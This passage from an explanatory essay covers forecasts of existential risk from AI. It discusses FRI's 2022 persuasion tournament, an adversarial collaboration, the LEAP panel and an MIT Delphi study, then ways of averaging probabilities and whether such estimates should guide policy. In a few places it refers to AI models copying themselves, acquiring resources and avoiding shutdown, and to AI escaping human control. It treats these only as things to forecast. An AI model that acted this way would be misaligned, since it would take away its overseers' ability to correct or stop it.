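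Karger and colleagues tested the method by randomly assigning people to different rewards. Those rewarded for predicting other forecasters' estimates were as accurate as those rewarded according to their Brier score, and both groups were more accurate than a third group that had no reward for accuracy. The test needed questions with known answers, so it can't show that the method works for forecasts about 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call such measures a "silver standard" and advise treating them warily. They propose also asking short-run questions about early warning signs, because those answers can be checked against what happens.

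### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) used this scoring method in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers.

The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, where they compared reasons and revised their forecasts. In the third stage, the organizers merged these into mixed teams, so that each group had to consider the other's arguments. In the last stage, participants read another team's arguments and could revise once more. FRI paid for accurate forecasts and for written reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

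For dates after 2030, participants gave their own forecast and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. Their reward depended on the predictions about others. A participant who put extinction at 10% but expected superforecasters to say 0.4% could report both numbers honestly without reducing their reward. The scoring therefore didn't push participants' own long-run forecasts toward the group's, but it didn't directly reward the accuracy of those forecasts either.

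The tournament produced separate figures for AI and for all causes, which people often confuse. In the table below, the AI figures come from Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), and the figures for all causes come from FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. "Catastrophe" means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" means a world population below 5,000.

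| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

The tournament's experts put the risk of extinction from AI at 3%, so quoting the tournament's 6% as that estimate doubles it. The 3% also comes from a smaller group of experts, because only about 30 AI specialists answered the AI questions.

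The two groups' estimates differed proportionally much more for the near future than for the whole century. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2030 was 0.02%, 200 times the superforecasters' 0.0001%. For extinction by 2100, the experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters'.

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe this century (4% against 2.13%), but much less likely to cause extinction (0.074% against 0.38%). They expected roughly one in six AI catastrophes to kill nearly everyone, compared with roughly one in fifty nuclear catastrophes.

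The teams spent much of their discussion on how AI could physically kill everyone. Doubters pointed to the logistics and to the millions of people in remote places, whom an AI system would have little reason to hunt down. Others replied that AI might wipe people out without hunting anybody, for example by cooling the planet to suit its own needs, and that it would only have to succeed once. The doubters' points are good reasons for a low estimate of extinction, but they don't show that losing control is unlikely, because people on a remote island could survive in a world that AI systems run. The tournament had no separate question about losing control without extinction.

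Different views about how soon powerful AI will arrive explain only part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, participants assumed that artificial general intelligence (AI that can cheaply replace human labor) would exist by 2070, and then estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. The superforecasters' median was 1%, up from 0.225% for AI extinction without that assumption. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. With that assumption in place, the experts' estimate was still six times as high. (The follow-up question didn't say that AI had to be the cause, so the increases are only approximate.)

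Both groups nevertheless wanted to spend more on AI risk. When they answered Hadshar's survey questions about how to divide an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among the various dangers, each group gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters who thought extinction from AI was unlikely could still think too few people were working on it.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with money offered for good arguments, didn't materially change either side's views. Participants have suggested several reasons. One, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning and thought the organizers had spread the debate too thinly over 59 questions. In comments on the announcement, others describe teams of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames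 and waits of more than a week for a reply.

The experts who finished the tournament may also have been unusual. According to one commenter, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Another commenter quotes FRI's report as finding that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The tournament therefore had a selection problem much like the surveys', despite its better procedure.

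The scores for predicting other people's forecasts seem to support the lower estimates. The median forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the fifth of superforecasters with the best scores and 0.24% among the top fifth of experts, though that second group had only five people. Superforecasters scored better than experts overall because they were better at predicting each other, and they had no advantage at predicting the experts. Many superforecasters know one another and have discussed forecasts for years, so their high scores may reflect familiarity instead of insight into AI. FRI's later paper, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, found the two groups about equally accurate at predicting events, based on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

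### Eight weeks of argument about AI

The stalemate may have occurred because participants hadn't argued about AI for long enough. FRI tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe recruiting 11 "skeptics" (nine superforecasters and two AI experts) and 11 "concerned" experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and others in the effective altruism community recommended the concerned experts.

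Over eight weeks, participants read background material, wrote forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

Participants forecast the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined this as extinction, or a collapse that kept either the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. This definition is narrower than the usual one because it excludes an outcome in which AI systems take permanent control of the planet but keep eight billion people comfortable.

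| Median forecast | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The skeptics' arguments may account for only part of the concerned group's five-point drop. Three of the six members who lowered their estimates gave a different reason. They thought catastrophe had become less likely because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

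The organizers chose participants because they disagreed, so neither 20% nor 0.12% represents the opinion of any wider group. The project helped rule out some explanations of the disagreement, such as lack of effort. Rosenberg and colleagues also found that each group could summarize the other's arguments well, though a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed an exception. The skeptics' account of the concerned group's view left out the first point that group made in explaining it, that many things have to go right for humanity to survive.

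Participants also searched for "cruxes", questions that would mostly be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find a model that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Skeptics who distrusted theoretical arguments said such a finding would worry them, and concerned participants said years without one would reassure them. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would, on average, shrink the gap between a typical pair of skeptical and concerned participants from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

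Cruxes do little to narrow the expected gap between forecasters for a mathematical reason. A consistent forecaster's current estimate must equal the average of the estimates they might hold after learning an answer, weighted by how likely each answer is. Suppose a concerned participant's estimate is 25%, and they see a 20% chance of some reassuring event. If the event would lower their estimate to 6.2%, its absence must raise it to 29.7%, because 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25. Now suppose a skeptic also gives the event a 20% chance, and would stay the less worried of the two either way. The skeptic's possible estimates also average out to their present one, so the *expected* gap between the two people equals today's gap. It can shrink only if they disagree about how likely the event is. In the tournament, the most and least worried participants had largely agreed about 45 shorter-run indicators,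 so they had few disagreements that events in the next few years could settle.

The two groups agreed on more than their headline figures suggest. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI will outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The skeptics gave a 30% chance that AI will cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives miserable within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%.

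Much of the dispute is therefore about how fast things will go wrong. When asked when AI will displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median skeptic said 2450. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing all humans will remain difficult, and how well society will respond to warnings.

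These differences came from different starting points. Skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of humans wiped out large mammals on most continents, and feared the same would happen to humans when something smarter arrives. Rosenberg and colleagues add that the concerned group was more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. One reader of the summary objected that long arguments about the future are usually wrong. That rule is reasonable but hard to apply here, because skeptics think extinction requires a long chain of unlikely events, while concerned participants think survival does.

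### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

FRI has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to track how opinions change over time. The panel began in June 2025 with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the US public, and is due to run monthly surveys until 2028. Its experts include economists, policy specialists, computer scientists and people from AI companies.

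The ninth wave, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, was about major risks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, members estimated the chance that AI will directly kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. With today's population, that means over 800 million deaths. Members gave conditional forecasts for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. These are the experts' median answers:

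| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

FRI describes this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk. That holds for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold.

In the rapid scenario, the experts' median estimate of the probability of a catastrophe of this size from *any* cause by 2100 was 15%. FRI also calculated AI's share of each respondent's total, and the median share was about two-thirds with rapid progress and 30% with slow progress. So a typical expert who assumed rapid progress attributed more of the risk to AI than to nuclear war, pandemics and all other causes combined.

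Each row of the table estimates the risk under one scenario, so an overall estimate has to weight the scenarios by how likely they are. If rapid progress has a 25% chance and slow progress 75%, the risk by 2100 is 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2%, or 4%. These weights are invented, and swapping them doubles the estimate to 8%.

The 4% calculation also leaves out a middle scenario, in which AI improves at a moderate pace, although many people would consider that the most likely of the three. In addition, combining the medians may not give the median of the experts' combined estimates. Suppose three experts gave estimates of 10%, 4% and 40% for rapid progress, and 0%, 2% and 8% for slow progress. The medians would be 10% and 2%, as in the survey, and combining them would give 4%. But applying the same weights to each expert's own estimates would give totals of 2.5%, 2.5% and 16%, with a median of 2.5%.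 In reality, each expert would also choose different weights.

The panel's earlier results can't be used to weight the scenarios, though they look as if they could. In the first wave, members predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most resembled each scenario, and on average they expected 23% to choose the rapid-progress scenario. FRI first reported this as a 23% probability of rapid progress and corrected it after readers objected. Someone who is almost sure that 23% of a panel will choose a scenario could still think the scenario has almost no chance of happening. Questions about other people's answers are useful for scoring, but the results are easy to mistake for forecasts of the event.

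Even assuming rapid progress, the LEAP experts' median in 2026 was lower than the 12% that AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave for an AI catastrophe by 2100. Both surveys set the threshold at 10% of humanity, but the tournament had about 30 AI specialists, while LEAP has a much larger panel from several professions. The drop is therefore weak evidence that experts have become less worried.

The low estimates also depend on forecasts of how society will react. Some LEAP members doubted that deaths would reach 10% of humanity because they expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first. If opponents of regulation cited these estimates and persuaded policymakers to do without such rules, they would remove one reason the estimates are low.

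#### A smaller disaster, and government limits on AI

Wave 9 allows a comparison with the public only for a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median estimate of the chance of this happening by the end of 2050 was 35% among the public, 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters.

Here the superforecasters were the most pessimistic of the three groups. In the 2022 tournament they had been far less worried than the experts about AI killing a tenth of humanity. They seem to think AI accidents and attacks are quite likely, but to doubt that the deaths would reach hundreds of millions. Members most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks or from AI errors in critical infrastructure.

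The panel also forecast when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave this a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The median superforecaster also gave it a 50% chance by 2030. Members who expected early action pointed to new EU enforcement powers due in August 2026 and to Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model, which they took as a sign that AI had become dangerous enough to restrict. Others thought that companies' voluntary restraint would make government action unnecessary, or that governments would regulate how people use AI rather than its release.

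Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count under the question's rules because the models had already been released. The 50% forecast therefore covers only one type of restriction, and governments may restrict AI in many other ways.

Members expected rapid progress to cause other harms too. In that scenario, the median expert saw a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. They also expected the FBI to record $70 billion in cybercrime losses in 2031, compared with $46 billion if progress is slow.

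### The Delphi study and its wide definition of catastrophe

A third kind of panel gave figures that look far more alarming. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries for a team at MIT and the University of Queensland. On average, the experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as usual.

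Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous expert to sway the group, and repetition lets people fix misunderstandings. The team ran three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. After the first and second, they sent out charts of the answers along with the experts' comments. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

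In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for each risk they knew about. A catastrophe could be more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a harm not measured in deaths or money, such as the collapse of democratic norms or of privacy.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With "pragmatic" safety measures |
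|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18% | 11% |
| Misaligned AI | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between AI developers | 16.6% | 7% |

By comparison, the median LEAP expert gave a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, even with rapid progress. Most of the difference probably comes from how the two studies define a catastrophe. LEAP required more than 800 million deaths, while the Delphi study requires one million and has other criteria that don't require any. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. If AI were responsible for five years of losses at that rate, the Delphi study would count them as a catastrophe even if no one were physically hurt.

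LEAP's question about smaller disasters allows a rough check because it also used a figure of $100 billion. The median expert gave that event a 62% chance by 2050. If it does happen by then, the median expert seems to have given a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 16%, close to the figures in the Delphi table. The match is partly luck, since an accident that killed 50 people would also count as LEAP's event. Still, it suggests that the two panels disagree much less about the future than 1% and 21.5% would imply.

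Other features of the study push its figures up. It reports means, which a few very high answers can raise, while FRI reports medians. Experts rated only the risks they specialized in, and specialists tend to think the danger they study is serious. Some had nominated themselves for the panel. Nobody earned a reward for accuracy, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts may be less well calibrated than practiced forecasters.

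None of the 24 risks corresponds exactly to loss of control. The category with the highest figure, "dangerous capabilities", covers AI that is good at deception, hacking or designing weapons, whether the harm comes from criminals, an accident or the AI system pursuing its own goals. Misaligned AI is the closest match, but its 17% covers anything misaligned systems might do that costs $100 billion, including damage that people could contain and repair. That figure is therefore not an estimate of the chance of losing control by 2030.

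It would also be a mistake to combine the risks as if they were independent. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%, but these risks overlap. An AI-designed pathogen could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and competition between developers makes several of the other risks worse. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe, and they warn readers not to infer from their results that it is high.

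The experts' answers differed most at the catastrophic end of the scale, particularly for risks without precedent, such as misaligned AI, and three rounds of feedback didn't resolve the disagreement. Saeri and colleagues suggest trying adversarial collaboration next, though FRI's eight-week attempt barely narrowed the same kind of disagreement.

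## Combining estimates and judging how far to trust them

When experts still disagree after months of argument, anyone who wants a single figure has to combine their answers, and the result can depend heavily on the method. Suppose five people put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%. The median is 5%, the mean is 17.2%, and the geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of about 4.4%. A campaigner could report 17% and a skeptic 4%, both using all five answers.

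### Three ways to average

The mean is (0.1 + 1 + 5 + 20 + 60) / 5, or 17.2. The geometric mean of the odds takes more steps. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a probability *p* becomes odds of *p* / (1 − *p*), and 20% becomes 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. With *n* answers, you multiply all the odds together, take the *n*th root, and turn the result, *O*, back into a probability:

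*O* = (0.0010 × 0.0101 × 0.0526 × 0.25 × 1.5)^(1/5) ≈ 0.046

*p* = *O* / (1 + *O*) = 0.046 / 1.046 ≈ 4.4%

This is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds, which *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) presents as perhaps the most natural way to think of it.

The three methods react very differently when one person changes their answer:

| Change to the five answers | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
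|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 17.2% | 4.4% |
| 60% becomes 90% | 5% | 23.2% | 6.1% |
| 0.1% becomes 0.001% | 5% | 17.2% | 1.8% |
| 0.1% becomes 0% | 5% | 17.2% | 0% |

In the last row, one person who thinks catastrophe is impossible brings the geometric result down to 0%, regardless of the other four answers. Some researchers in the 2023 survey answered 0%, so the geometric method would also give 0% for the whole survey. An analyst could replace the zeros with a small number, but the result would then depend on which number they picked.

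The mean is the right choice if one of the five people has the correct probability and you can't tell which. *Average probabilities, not log odds* makes this case, and adds that the mean keeps probabilities consistent with each other. Suppose exactly one of three companies will win a contract, and each of three experts gives a different company 50% and the other two 25% each. The mean gives each company a third, for a total of 100%. The geometric method gives each company 32.5%, for a total of only about 97%.

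The geometric method also handles new evidence consistently. If new evidence doubles everyone's odds of catastrophe, the geometric mean of the odds doubles too, just as one person's odds would. The arithmetic mean of the five answers rises only from 17.2% to 24%, whereas a single person who started at 17.2% would move to 29%. Baccelli and Stewart (2023) prove a related result in *Support for Geometric Pooling*. Under certain assumptions, the geometric method gives the same answer as treating each opinion as evidence and updating on it by the rules of probability. The arithmetic mean can't do this except in trivial cases.

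In *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) show that the mean corresponds to scoring forecasters with the Brier score, and the geometric method to scoring them with the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. If an unlikely event occurs, forecasters who gave it 1% and 0.1% get nearly the same Brier score (0.980 and 0.998), but their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −6.9. Someone who thinks 1% and 0.1% are very different forecasts therefore has a reason to prefer the geometric method. The choice matters less when no estimate is close to 0% or 100%. In one of their examples, three weather models put the chance of a hurricane hitting Miami at 10%, 25% and 70%. The mean is 35%, and the geometric method gives 31%.

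The median has less theory behind it but does well in practice, because one careless or eccentric answer can't move it far. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, compares human forecasts on questions with known answers. For superforecasters, the median scored slightly better than the mean (0.1110 against 0.1123, where lower is better). The gap was much larger for the general public (0.1450 against 0.1586), probably because more of their answers were extreme. These results don't show that the median is best for estimates of extinction risk, since the methods differ most when some answers are near zero, and nobody can score forecasts of extinction.

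No formula for combining estimates can always be right if it uses only the estimates themselves. Suppose two doctors both start out thinking that a patient has a 50% chance of some disease, run separate tests, and each arrive at 25%. Every averaging method gives 25%. But each test counted three to one against the disease, so together they count nine to one against it, and the correct answer is 10%. AI experts share more of their evidence than these doctors do, because they have mostly read the same papers and arguments. If ten of them repeat one argument, they provide little more evidence than one expert would.

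The method used to combine estimates can greatly change the result. In the contest essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates put the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6% and argued that "means are misleading" when a forecast multiplies several very uncertain steps. To see why, suppose three things must go wrong, and for each you think the chance is either 10% or 90% but have no idea which. Of the eight equally likely combinations, the risk is below 1% in four, about 8% in three, and 73% in one. The mean is 12.5%, which is higher than the risk in seven of the eight. Bates is right that this mean describes the typical case poorly, but someone who can't find out which combination is real still faces a 12.5% chance of catastrophe.

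### When the group is split

A single figure is least useful when a group has divided into camps. At the end of the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week project, the median concerned participant gave 20% and the median skeptic 0.12%. The mean of those two numbers is about 10%, and the geometric mean of the odds gives 1.7%. Neither is close to what a typical member of either camp believes. The median of the whole group can be unstable, because in a group split 51 to 49 it can jump from 0.12% to 20% when two people switch sides.

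It isn't clear that AI researchers in general have split into two camps. Field found two clusters of beliefs, which he calls "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent", and *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites this as evidence of polarization. But Field found correlations between beliefs, which a smooth range of opinion can also produce, just as height and weight are correlated even though people don't fall into two distinct size groups.

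Publishing the spread of answers avoids some of these problems. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median estimate of extinction risk from AI was 3%, but the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%. Each expert's own uncertainty matters too. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) asked panelists for ranges on many questions about AI's progress and effects. Disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the total variation in forecasts, and uncertainty within each expert's own forecast accounted for the other 49%. A reader who consulted only one expert would therefore miss about half of the variation, even if that expert reported their uncertainty accurately.

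### How forecasters did on questions with answers

Whichever average an analyst picks, it can only be as good as the forecasts that go into it. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI. These are the probabilities they had given to what actually happened:

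| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score that AI reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

An outcome with a probability of 2.3% should happen about once in 43 tries, so one such surprise would be little evidence that the estimates were wrong. Four surprises in the same direction look like stronger evidence, but they aren't independent, because much the same advances in language models led to all of them.

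Forecasters also overestimated progress in some technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed. In both cases, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did, as they had with AI. This made the experts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology, which is partly why the two groups' overall accuracy was about equal.

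The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. But individuals did no better than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. Even the medians didn't beat the trend rule.

In a newer test, Epoch AI reviewed forecasts for 2025 from 421 people, most of whom had heard about the survey through social media or a newsletter on AI. They were far more worried than the researchers in the 2023 survey. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every task better than humans would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction.

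| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
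| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

Forecasters did well on the benchmarks, where their main miss was hacking. They did worse on revenue and public concern, which depend on what people do with AI. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear danger to "high", which it did. They gave a 65% chance that it would raise its rating for autonomy, which covers abilities such as avoiding shutdown, from low to medium, and it did that too. OpenAI set both ratings itself, so forecasters had to predict the company's judgment as well as its models' abilities.

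These results cover one year, and the scores available when people answered gave them a good starting point. The 2022 participants had to forecast up to three years ahead, and most of them answered before ChatGPT was released.

#### An early solution to a Millennium Prize problem

One of the expert panel's forecasts for 2040 has already been tested. It concerned the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, only one of which had been solved by 2025. According to Murphy and colleagues, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81%, and another quarter gave less than 30%. The panel answered between August 18 and September 15, 2025, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that OpenAI published a solution to one of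 the problems, Navier–Stokes, on September 8, 2026. About 10,000 AI agents found the computer-checked proof in 88 hours. It shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.

The solution favors the experts who gave higher numbers, but it doesn't show that 60% was wrong, since events with a 60% chance should usually happen. If you had equally trusted two experts, one who said 81% and one who said 30%, the chance that the first expert's forecast is the better one would now be 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.30), or 73%.

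The timing is more surprising than the result. Someone who gave a 60% chance of a solution by 2040, and thought it equally likely to come in any year that began without one, would have given the first year only about a 6% chance. Together with the Olympiad result, this is decent evidence that forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would progress in mathematics. It is weaker evidence about AI in general, because mathematics suits AI unusually well, since a computer can check a proof and a failed attempt harms nobody. Judging the panel by its most striking question would also be a mistake, because its forecasts that AI will assist with 18% of US work hours and use 7% of US electricity by 2030 could still turn out too high.

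### Why skill with capabilities may not carry over

The evidence so far doesn't show that people who worry more about AI have predicted its progress better than others, which might have been a reason to trust their estimates of catastrophe more. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-run risks. This is a weak test, because the accuracy score includes questions about hydrogen prices as well as AI. In the survey that Epoch AI reviewed, people who expected machines to outdo humans at everything by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

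A forecaster estimating the risk of catastrophe must judge what goals AI systems will have, whether people can contain them, and how governments will react, as well as how capable the systems will become. In the eight-week project, skeptics and concerned participants largely agreed about future capabilities, yet their estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe differed by a factor of more than 150. Even perfect forecasts of benchmark results could not have shown which group was right about the other questions.

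People who forecast AI capabilities also have trends to work with. They can predict next year's score on a coding test by extrapolating from past scores. The same method applied to human extinction predicts every year that it won't happen. That forecast has always been right so far, and it would keep being right until the year extinction occurred.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND, that even forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive have no track record to check. These forecasts also tend to change a lot. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers, the median date moved 13 years earlier for machines that outdo humans at every task and 48 years earlier for full automation of labor. The risk estimates in those surveys barely changed. Either the researchers think timing has little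 to do with danger, or they didn't base either answer on the other.

### Should these probabilities guide policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should ignore such estimates. Their case rests partly on the liberal democratic principle that the state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that restricts AI because of a 10% risk must therefore be able to explain where the 10% came from. They consider three possible explanations and reject all of them.

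A forecaster could estimate risk from a set of similar past cases, which statisticians call a reference class. Insurers, for example, estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution as reference classes for AI catastrophe, but neither shows whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

A forecaster could instead rely on a tested theory, even for an event nobody has seen. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and can work out how often large ones should occur. Physicists can use data from nuclear tests to estimate how much dust would darken the sky. No comparable theory exists for AI, because the outcome depends on technology and politics as well as physics.

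That leaves personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". Geoffrey Hinton largely agrees. He called any such figure "a wild guess" in CNN remarks that Axios quoted, but he still gives a number and warns about the danger. A guess could be far too high or far too low, so calling an estimate a guess doesn't imply that the risk is small.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record, a common reason to trust someone's judgment, cannot show skill at judging very rare events. They imagine a perfect forecaster and a rival who is equally good except that she never gives a probability below 1%, even for one-in-a-million events. They calculate that telling the two apart would take about a hundred million forecasts from each with the logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

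Those numbers are much too high because they were calculated for two people forecasting different events, where luck outweighs the small difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out. The test then needs roughly 100,000 questions with either score, or roughly 1,000 if every question is about an event with a true chance below 1%. A tournament on rare events such as coups and dam failures could therefore identify people who exaggerate small risks. It wouldn't show that skill at predicting dam failures carries over to AI, so their first objection still holds.

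Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and a high p(doom) can signal membership in the AI safety community. The logarithmic score also gives a forecaster who is unsure a reason to aim high, because the penalty for giving 0% to something that happens is infinite. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that there are also reasons for estimates to be too low, but set these aside because the people demanding restrictions rely on high estimates and so bear the burden of proof.

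One recommendation is that governments, if they must use some forecast, should trust superforecasters over AI experts, because past research found generalists more accurate than specialists. That advice now looks weaker, because superforecasters did poorly on the AI questions in a forecasting tournament.

#### Deciding without a number

A government deciding whether to adopt an AI safety rule relies on some probability of catastrophe, even if it refuses to state one. Suppose a rule would cost $10 billion and prevent one in ten AI catastrophes, each of which would do $100 trillion of damage. The rule's expected benefit exceeds its cost if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.1%. A government that knows this and rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if the chance were lower, without having to defend that estimate.

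This reply is right that officials can't avoid taking a position on whether the risk is above 0.1%, but it doesn't show that a survey median is a good guide to the answer. It also requires an estimate of how well the rule works, which is often just as uncertain.

A commenter on the essay noticed a related problem. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to *increase* existential risk, but if nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how they know what would increase it. They recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible. The commenter replied that the policies should also help if the risk is high, which is a much harder requirement to meet.

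Sarma and colleagues suggest using forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for, instead of arguing over exact probabilities. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. This approach is sensible, but it still relies on probabilities. Planners don't prepare for an alien invasion, because they think it far less likely than a war over Taiwan. A rough estimate is enough to include loss of control among the scenarios to prepare for, but deciding how much to spend on it requires a more precise estimate.

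They also suggest asking how the risk would change under different policies. Another reader of the essay used asteroids to explain why this matters. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth, governments would probably try to deflect it, so the overall chance of extinction by asteroid is lower than the chance of an impact with no defense. It would be absurd to cancel the deflection program because the overall chance was low. A bare p(doom) can mislead policymakers in the same way, because it already includes the forecaster's guess about what governments will do.

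Narayanan and Kapoor's best example of a misused number may support using numbers. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, baffled experts by calling herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as proof that people can't interpret such figures. But if Khan had said only that she was optimistic, nobody would have learned that she saw about a one-in-seven chance of disaster.

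The deeper disagreement is about who has to prove their case. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden on those who want to restrict AI, because restrictions limit people's freedom. Someone who thinks the risk is real can answer that building AI also imposes that risk on people who never agreed to it. Better forecasts would not settle which claim should take priority.

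## What the public says, and what polls can measure

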